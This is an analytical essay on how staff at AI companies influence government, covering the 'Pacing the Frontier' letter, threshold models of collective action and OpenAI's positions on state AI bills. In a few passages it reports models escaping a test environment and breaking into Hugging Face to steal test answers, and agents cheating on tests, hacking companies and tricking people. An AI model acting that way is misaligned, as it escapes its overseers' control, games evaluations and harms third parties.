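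The link between scarcity and political influence is harder to document. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is how staff hope their leverage will work, but the claim comes from one anonymous source. Anthropic's share prospectus lists failure to keep key staff among the risks to the business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies routinely list that risk, so its inclusion is weak evidence of staff leverage.

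People can also use their bargaining power for other things. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left the team that builds ByteDance's main models within a year, and about 30 of them joined its competitor Tencent. These engineers were as scarce as their American counterparts, and they seem to have used their position to get better jobs. Companies can also cope with steady turnover. By one count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, and it kept building models. A resignation hurts an employer much more when colleagues may follow.

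Some employees also have more leverage than others. A company may fall behind within months if it loses the person who runs its largest training experiments. Losing a safety researcher may hurt its reputation but need not delay its next product. OpenAI evidently thought it could withstand the consequences of dismissing the three safety researchers.

#### Can AI replace the people who build it?

Lovely argues that the power of AI workers is near its peak because they are trying to automate their own jobs. Anthropic's figures give this argument some support. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, says that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.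 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's prospectus, says that Anthropic intends to "close the loop", so that its models do the research that produces better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

These numbers should be treated with caution because people still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully had needed human intervention. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did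 all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Employers are also still hiring. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a researcher to study AI that improves itself, at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, according to Techlusive's *OpenAI hires humans to study a future where AI automates their jobs* (2026). That month Altman said that the company could "totally fail" to build a true automated researcher. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet improve itself without people.

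Partial automation would not necessarily weaken everyone equally. If agents write the code and run the experiments, the work will depend more on the people who choose the questions and judge the answers, and their bargaining power may rise for a time. Ordinary engineers would lose theirs sooner, since a company could keep much of its work going through a walkout. Influence would then pass from the thousand people who can sign a letter to a few dozen whom the chief executive could not easily replace. This is a guess. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that researchers who warn that AI could weaken workers' bargaining power are describing a possible outcome, not one they have measured. Reports from November 2026 still described extraordinary pay.

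### Knowledge

Employees work with a model for months before the public sees it, and they hear of accidents that their company may never announce. Officials often know too little even to ask about these accidents. The US government has tried to narrow this gap. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). But the arrangement is voluntary, and officials would not learn much about what went wrong during training from 30 days with a finished model.

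Congress is in a weaker position than the executive branch, partly by its own choice. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that examined technical questions for its committees. The OTA wrote about 750 reports under a board of a dozen legislators, split evenly between the two parties. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* illustrates the OTA's purpose with a law Congress considered in 1980, which would have made manufacturers put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. The manufacturers said the markers would be expensive and useless, while the police, aviation officials and weapons engineers had their own views. The OTA gathered the evidence and found that the markers could help investigators but raised real concerns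 about safety and cost. Congress decided against the requirement, as the manufacturers wanted, but it had the OTA's findings and did not have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

A team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has done some of this work since 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. Company-funded briefings fill much of the remaining gap. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million. Six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026).

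Independent experts are also becoming harder to find. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, along with the expertise society needs to govern AI. A legislator who wants to check an AI company employee's claims may therefore have to ask an employee of another AI company.

Five House members from both parties introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 that would revive the OTA under another name. The office would have to answer lawmakers' requests within 14 days and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The bill's prospects look poor because similar bills have failed since 2019, Congress had about two months left to pass this one, and it specified no funding, as FedScoop's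 *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* reported. The latest funding request was for $6 million, but Zach Graves, who has long argued for reviving the office, told Transformer that a real equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

Ignorance in government does not automatically help staff, because their managers have the same knowledge, usually in more detail, and also have lobbyists. The New Republic argues that Congress is already "drowning in advice" and lacks the means to work out which of it is true. If an engineer says a model is dangerous and the company says it is safe, the two claims may cancel out for a legislator, especially if the engineer cannot show the evidence without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Staff have the most influence when they can point to evidence that officials can check. A revived Office of Technology Assessment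 (OTA) would make Congress less dependent on insiders, but it would also make accurate insiders more likely to be believed.

### Credibility

An official who cannot check a claim can still consider who is making it and what that person gives up by doing so. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the clearest recent example. He was 27, had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and left the industry, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). The next day, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make models behave as intended, said he agreed with Coxon. The New Republic reported that warnings like these had "very suddenly shaken Washington".

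A simple calculation shows why a costly warning should carry more weight. The numbers are invented. Suppose an official believes that one new model in ten is dangerous. A campaigner whose job is to raise alarms warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous models, but also about 60 per cent of the safe ones. An engineer inside the company risks her job and her shares by speaking. She warns about only 50 per cent of the dangerous models, and about 5 per cent of the safe ones. Over 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, their records would look like this:

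| Who warns | Warnings about the 100 dangerous models | Warnings about the 900 safe models | Chance that a warned-about model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | 90 | 540 | 90 in 630, about 14% |
| Insider | 50 | 45 | 50 in 95, about 53% |

The campaigner's warning raises the official's estimate that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent, and the insider's raises it to about 53 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, produces the same answer more quickly. The official starts with odds of 1 to 9. She multiplies them by how many times more likely the warning is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. That ratio is 1.5 for the campaigner (90 divided by 60) and 10 for the insider (50 divided by 5), so the insider's warning brings the odds to 10 to 9.

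The insider misses more dangers than the campaigner does. Her only advantage is that she rarely raises a false alarm, because she loses so much by warning. If warnings brought insiders fame or a better job, and they began to warn about 30 per cent of safe models, a warning would raise the official's estimate of the danger only to about 16 per cent. Giving up a fortune shows that the insider is sincere, but she can still be mistaken, as she is in 45 of her 95 warnings in the original example.

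An insider's silence gives the official only weak evidence of safety. If the insider says nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent, because half of the insiders who know of a danger keep quiet. Stricter non-disclosure agreements would make silence even weaker evidence.

Coxon's resignation was stronger evidence of sincerity than words alone, which are easier to fake. Anthropic now asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Fortune (2026). One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had honestly answered that he would not be happy. But a candidate who wants the job can easily claim that he would accept the loss, so the company learns little from that answer.

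How far a thousand insiders should move the official depends on whether each learned of the danger separately. If they did, and the first moves her to 53 per cent, a second would take the odds from 10:9 to 100:9, or about 92 per cent, and a third would take them past 99 per cent. But suppose that all thousand have read the same internal memo, so that they are all wrong if it is wrong, and that everyone who reads an alarming memo signs. Once the official has seen the first signature, she knows that the memo was alarming, and she learns nothing more about the model from the other 999.

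Signatures on a real letter are only partly independent of one another. Signers from rival companies have worked with different models, so a letter that crosses company lines carries more independent evidence than one from a single team. A large number of signers also makes it less likely that the first one had a grudge or misread the evidence. But people often sign because a colleague they admire has signed. The number of signatures is therefore a much better guide to how many employees the company might lose if it ignored them than to whether the letter is right.

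### Solidarity

Most people would rather not be the first to sign. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person will join.

Suppose 100 employees have thresholds from 0 to 99, where a threshold is the number of signatures a person needs to see before signing a protest letter. The person with threshold 0 signs first, which prompts the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have signed. But if the person with threshold 1 needed to see two signatures instead, nobody would sign second, and the letter would end with one name. A manager would conclude that the company had one troublemaker and 99 contented employees, although the staff's opinions were almost the same as in the first case.

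An organiser can close this gap with a confidential list, which she promises to publish only when it has 50 names. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, because their name will be published only alongside at least 49 others. In the second group, exactly 50 people qualify: one with threshold 0, two with threshold 2, and 47 with thresholds from 3 to 49. Once the organiser publishes their names, the person with threshold 50 signs, and the rest follow until all 100 have signed.

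In this case a list released at three names would have worked as well. A higher number helps when the gap is wider. If the thirty people with thresholds from 1 to 30 all wanted 31 companions instead, a list set for release at 20 names would never reach that number, while one set for 50 still would. But a higher number requires more people to trust the organiser with a secret that could end their careers. If the list leaks at 30 names, those thirty people are exposed without the protection they were promised.

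Granovetter's model leaves out that people care who has signed as well as how many. When the head of a research team endorses a warning, as happened at Anthropic after Coxon left, a junior colleague may need far fewer other signatures before adding their own. If an employer dismisses someone, everyone who hears about it may need more signatures before they sign.

The most successful collective threat by AI staff so far was about how their own company was run. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign, and threatening to leave for Microsoft if they refused. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman. Within five days of his dismissal,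 Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were set to leave the board.

The OpenAI staff were in an unusually strong position because Microsoft had said it would hire all of them. They would have lost little by leaving, while OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. Employees could also see who else had signed, and once most of the company had, an employee probably risked more by not signing than by signing.

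The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was likely to collapse if Altman stayed out. Sutskever later testified in court that his own stake was worth about $7 billion, according to tportal. Many employees no doubt also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and the letter doesn't show how much the money mattered compared with those motives. The letter was weak evidence that Altman ought to run the company, by the same reasoning that makes Coxon's warning persuasive.

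It was an impressive show of strength, but by staff whose convictions matched their financial interests as shareholders. Those motives may have conflicted in the July 2026 petition for regulation. Its signers were a small part of the industry's staff, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, and they did not threaten to leave.

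## What did the "Pacing the Frontier" letter ask for, and what followed?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed letter published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It made no other request and no threats. Pacing means controlling the speed of AI development across companies and countries, including being able to slow it. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors.

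"Pacing the Frontier" says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. It argues that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but that new systems might arrive faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Society may therefore need to buy time, the letter says, but any company or country that slows down alone will lose ground to its rivals. The signers wanted the new effort to build on existing monitoring of model releases, which presumably includes the voluntary federal reviews Trump ordered in June.

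A week before the letter was published, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (Dom, 2026) describes the letter as a response to this breach. But the organisers had probably started before the disclosure, since collecting more than a thousand signatures at competing companies usually takes longer than a week. The disclosure may then have brought in more signers.

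### Organisers and signers

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter opened with 1,134 signatures. People could keep signing on its website, and a day later the count was 1,224.

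akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved on the first day, counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Anyone can compare the named signers with public staff profiles. For the anonymous ones, almost a quarter of the total, outsiders have to trust the organisers. The organisers did know the identity of at least one person who appears under a pseudonym. An OpenAI researcher known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name and that they changed it because they thought the pseudonym was cooler.

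| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Smaller groups of signatories came from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* also lists the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

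The signers were a small minority of their colleagues. In an estimate included in thezvi's post, Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. These percentages are rough, and the DeepMind figure is too high because the Google signatures include people from other parts of the company, such as its cloud business.

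Senior people signed at a much higher rate. They included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman did not sign. The senior signatures probably made it easier for junior colleagues to sign, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. Not all signatories work on the models; they also included a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector. Jacob Coxon, who was still at Anthropic, also signed.

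### The means to slow down, without a slowdown

"Pacing the Frontier" asked for a way to slow AI development if needed, but did not ask anyone to slow down in July 2026. Signers did not have to agree on how dangerous AI is or what the main danger is. According to thezvi, these choices were deliberate, as was the use of "pace", which has fewer past associations than "pause" or "shutdown".

People with very different views accepted this wording, as the signers' comments on the website show. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that governments might soon want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done badly, but he signed because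 he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one. OpenAI's Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead. Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that by slowing down she meant moving more effort into safety research, not doing less research.

Because the letter is so broad, signing it committed people to very little. It sets no deadline, doesn't define how fast is too fast, and doesn't say what the signers will do if the government refuses. Someone could agree with all of it and still oppose every slowdown proposed later. A government could also satisfy the text by doing very little, such as funding a study. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but noted that people would need "much more clarity" about what the ability to pace AI development means.

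Signers also differed on what was stopping companies from slowing down. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff at every company, in both China and America, could see that the others wanted it too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a more demanding view, that companies need government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

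Which view is right depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 2, racing while the other slows down at 2.5, and slowing down alone at 0. Each company will then prefer to slow down if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will. At 80 per cent the two choices are equal, because slowing down is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and racing is worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. A letter showing that many of the rival's staff want a slowdown might provide some of this confidence, and inspections could provide the rest.

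But if racing ahead is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so no amount of confidence is enough and only penalties could change its choice. The signers left the most difficult part of the problem open, because "technical and governance tools" could mean inspections, penalties or both, and governments would find penalties much harder to agree on than inspections.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, which says that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argued that if some engineers gave a bridge a 2 to 20 per cent chance of collapse and others gave it more than 90 per cent, nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also thought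 most readers would take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signers meant the end of human control.

thezvi replied that the ambiguity was intentional and that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less important signers. This is plausible, though nobody circulated a blunter version to find out. Soares still has a point about what officials can learn from the text. An official who reads only the letter will know that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but not that some of them fear for human survival.

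Several news reports made the letter sound stronger than it was. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. According to Dom's headline, they had asked governments to "decelerate" the industry. Washenko called the letter a petition for regulation, but it does not ask for a rule that would bind any company. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Such reports may have brought the letter more attention than its cautious text would have, but they also made it easier for opponents to attack.

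### Endorsement by the employers

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter when it came out. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research, published in June, pointed to the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to CNN.

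The endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic make the staff letter more useful to a government, because officials who might hesitate to act against the industry now know that two of its leading companies say they would cooperate. The endorsements also make it hard for anyone at either company to dismiss the signers as a disgruntled fringe.

Company backing makes the signatures weaker evidence of conviction. An employee who could lose her job for giving a warning is more believable than one whose chief executive has signed the same letter. Anthropic's staff supplied almost half the signatures, and most of them probably risked little by signing. The 267 anonymous signers may have thought signing was riskier, or may have wanted privacy. The signatures from Google and Meta are better evidence of staff opinion than those from Anthropic, because neither company had publicly backed the letter when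 it appeared.

There is also little sign that the letter changed either company's mind. Anthropic had argued in its paper a month earlier that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development. According to OpenAI employee Jason Wolfe, his company had already said that democratic processes, rather than individual companies, should decide the pace of progress. Both companies also announced their support too quickly for the public response to have influenced them. Staff may have persuaded managers in private beforehand, but the letter could equally have spread an argument that Anthropic's management had already adopted.

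The companies could endorse the letter while changing almost nothing about what they did. Both supported tools that did not exist yet and that a government would have to take the lead in developing, and neither promised to slow down in the meantime. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, had noticed this gap, and in his comment he asked companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government became involved.

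### Criticisms and replies

Washenko doubted that petitioning this government could achieve anything, because it had been haphazard about regulating AI and belligerent towards international collaboration. The letter therefore looked like a gesture its signers "must know is futile", though Washenko added that the growing number of security incidents might be enough to bring action. The administration's own recent actions were stronger evidence that the letter was not futile. Nolan reported that in the two months before the letter, the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Officials were evidently willing to hold back individual models, though with few published rules, but this does not show that they would help other countries build a system for holding back all models.

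Other critics suspected commercial motives, since rules that slow frontier AI development could protect the companies already leading it. Some signers were also uneasy about this. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it governs. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many plans for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. He argued for designing a mechanism early, since one invented in a crisis would probably be bad.

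Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought the agreement among bitter rivals was striking and deserved attention. The agreement counts against the simplest version of the charge that pacing protects incumbents. A freeze would help the leading companies and hurt those trying to catch up, yet staff from both signed. But both kinds of company could still share an interest in keeping out newcomers. The letter doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on the design of tools that nobody has built.

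The most politically influential objection is that slowing down would let China take the lead. Supporters replied that the signers had asked for an international effort because they did not want any country to slow down alone. Some experts compared such an effort to nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits because it can check that the other is keeping to them. Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the letter, argued that an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

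This reply counters the claim that the letter would weaken America, but it assumes that the two governments can verify each other's compliance. That is harder with AI than with missiles, which are large and can be counted, because a training run is a computation in a data centre and an improved training method may leave nothing visible from outside. Several signers also mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as an obstacle even to a slowdown among American companies alone.

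### What followed, and what the letter caused

On the day the letter appeared, Altman, a chief executive who had not signed it, said in a podcast interview that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. He gave the Hugging Face breach as his reason, calling it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", so the letter may not have prompted his remarks.

The breach also makes it hard to tell whether the letter caused the later events. It came a week before the letter and pushed people in the same direction, so either could have prompted the measures that followed.

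Five weeks later, on 3 September, five state legislators who had led the passage of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California adopted some of the letter's language. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on companies to "pace the frontier" together. It asked all frontier companies to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that independent third parties could verify. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they turned to the companies.

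The timing and the shared phrase suggest that the letter had some influence, but Bores and colleagues did not mention it. They cited AI agents that had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. As sponsors of earlier safety laws, they would probably have spoken out anyway. The letter may have given them some wording, and perhaps some confidence that staff would welcome a stronger demand than the one staff had signed.

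On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These promises went further than the July endorsements because they required the companies themselves to act. Since Amodei had signed the letter and his company had made the letter's central argument in June, the essay is better evidence of his own views than of pressure from his staff.

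The White House took up parts of the subject but did not accept the idea of slowing down. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and, the Associated Press reported, vowed never to "stifle" AI.

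The accord came after the letter but would probably have looked much the same without it. The signers had asked for an international effort to make a slowdown possible, while the accord covers how American companies control and audit their own models. Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, made two weeks earlier, is a closer precedent, and a summer of security incidents had given both the president and the companies reasons to show that they were acting. The accord may still prove useful to the signers, because audits could one day help to verify a slowdown.

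An agreement with China came closer to what the letter asked for. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Any system for pacing AI worldwide would need such contacts. But two governments can warn each other about accidents without limiting AI development, just as the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not reduce the number of missiles.

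The timing of the decision is also uncertain. Officials usually prepare summits well in advance, and AI may have been on the agenda before July. Each government also had its own reasons to want a warning if the other's AI agents escaped control. Before crediting the letter, one would want a memo or a negotiator's account showing that it put the subject on the agenda or changed what American officials asked for.

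American agencies did produce some technical guidance. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices include being able to block or shut down an agent quickly, and starting or resuming a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with the safeguards. This would help a company stop its own work, but wouldn't assure it that its competitors will stop too. The guidance is mostly about agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, as happened at Hugging Face, so the breach explains the guidance better than the letter does.

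The letter may have had more influence on the AI risk report that Trump commissioned from his science advisers in November, since a thousand people in the industry had used it to tell his government that the risks were real. But Coxon's resignation and the incidents of the summer had also pointed to those risks, and a report does not create the international effort that the signers requested.

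## How does pressure on an employer change what governments do?

"Pacing the Frontier" addressed the government directly, but staff can also influence government indirectly by objecting to their employer's political activity, such as its opposition to a bill. Managers compare what the company gains from its position with what it would lose if people resigned, turned down job offers or criticised it in public. If the unrest looks more harmful than a concession, the company changes its position. Lawmakers who want the bill then have one fewer opponent, and perhaps a supporter who can tell their hesitant colleagues that the rules are workable.

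Each of these steps can fail. Staff may not know what their company is asking lawmakers for. Managers may wait for the anger to pass, or concede only something they don't mind giving up. Lawmakers may keep hearing the old position from a trade association, or from a political group that the company's executives fund. And if a bill already has the votes to pass, the company's support won't change the outcome.

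Managers also give in to staff most easily when the company's opposition to a bill would have little effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill would cost a company $40 million, and that staff unrest would cost it $5 million if it kept opposing the bill. In a close vote, the company's opposition might cut the bill's chance of passing from 50 to 30 per cent. That reduction is worth a fifth of $40 million, or $8 million, so the company keeps opposing the bill and puts up with the unrest. If the bill is popular, opposition might cut its chance only from 98 to 95 per cent, which is worth $1.2 million. The company then gives in, but this raises the bill's chance of passing by only three percentage points. Staff will therefore tend to win their visible victories on bills that would have passed anyway.

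### OpenAI and the state laws

In 2026 OpenAI at first supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees complained to the global affairs team about some of the company's policy actions and its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* cites an employee who described a tense meeting in May with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Within weeks of the complaints, OpenAI dropped the liability bill and backed a much stricter one, Senate Bill 315.

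SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take enormous computing power to train. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). They must also pay an outside auditor to check each year that they follow their framework, a requirement no other state had imposed. The state attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, and the law takes effect in 2028, as CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported.

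OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois AI safety bill. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. OpenAI announced its endorsement on X the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July.

The timing fits the employees' account only loosely. CBS News reported that OpenAI supported SB 315 throughout its passage, which began in committee on 13 May. Either the complaints changed the company's position very quickly, or it was already moving towards supporting the bill when staff confronted Lehane.

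OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support SB 315. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to build a "de facto" national standard. The bill closely followed laws that California and New York had passed in 2025, so the yearly audit was the main new burden for OpenAI. In return, the company got similar rules in three large states, which Congress might one day copy. Lehane calls this strategy "reverse federalism".

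OpenAI's support probably didn't decide the outcome, since nobody in the House voted no, but it may have made the majority larger. TechNet, an industry coalition, complained that the audits would require highly subjective judgements without national standards, and legislators could answer that two of the companies facing those audits were in favour. OpenAI's withdrawal from the liability bill may have mattered more, because a bill that protects AI companies loses much of its appeal when a leading AI company no longer wants it.

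In California, OpenAI moved even later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced on 9 September that the company supported four state bills, including Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. SB 813 creates a process for the state to designate independent organisations that can verify the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. It bars auditors from assessing their own earlier work, or from auditing a company if they have an interest that would impair their objectivity.

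According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires an AI company to commission an audit, although a company that does so may reduce its liability for harm. OpenAI was therefore endorsing duties that fall mostly on others. Those duties may still grow, since on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to carry out parts of both laws about a year early and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

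OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, after the legislature had passed them, so its endorsement could influence only his signature. He was not certain to sign, since he had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both of these bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's support may have made him more comfortable signing, but he had probably decided before that day.

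Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation and candidates who favoured it, and towards working with lawmakers in several states. A company spokesperson, however, told her that OpenAI has a lot of internal debate but that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" is the technology and how quickly it is advancing. Lehane's post likewise says the company reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. It does not mention pressure from staff, but a company would be unlikely to publicise such pressure.

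The two explanations overlap. Lehane cited an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" about the rise of machine intelligence. A policy team learns what new models can do mainly from the researchers who build and test them, so researchers may have changed the company's position by informing its managers as well as by upsetting them. However, an essay by one senior executive does not show that there was a wider staff revolt.

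The Hugging Face breach in July may also help to explain OpenAI's position in September, but it came too late to explain the company's position in May. Public hostility to AI and the expectation that some regulation was coming anyway could have influenced the company both times.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, is a rough comparison for OpenAI. It faced the same public mood and the same bills, but it does not need safety-minded researchers to build its products. The American Innovators Network, a group it backs, opposed SB 315. Staff pressure at OpenAI could explain this difference, but so could commercial interest. The network represents start-ups and small companies that fear the cost of audits, even though the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million.

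On this evidence, staff probably hastened OpenAI's change in May and may have caused it. The September endorsements are easier to explain without them.

### Brockman's donations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had never made a political donation larger than $5,400 before 2025. That year he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump and $25 million to Leading the Future, and promised Leading the Future another $25 million in 2026. Brockman said he wanted to support the few politicians willing to defend AI despite its unpopularity, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, citing a WIRED interview. Some employees thought the donations went beyond what the business needed.

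Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders together gave $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group says it wants a national framework for AI and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay" development. The group and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

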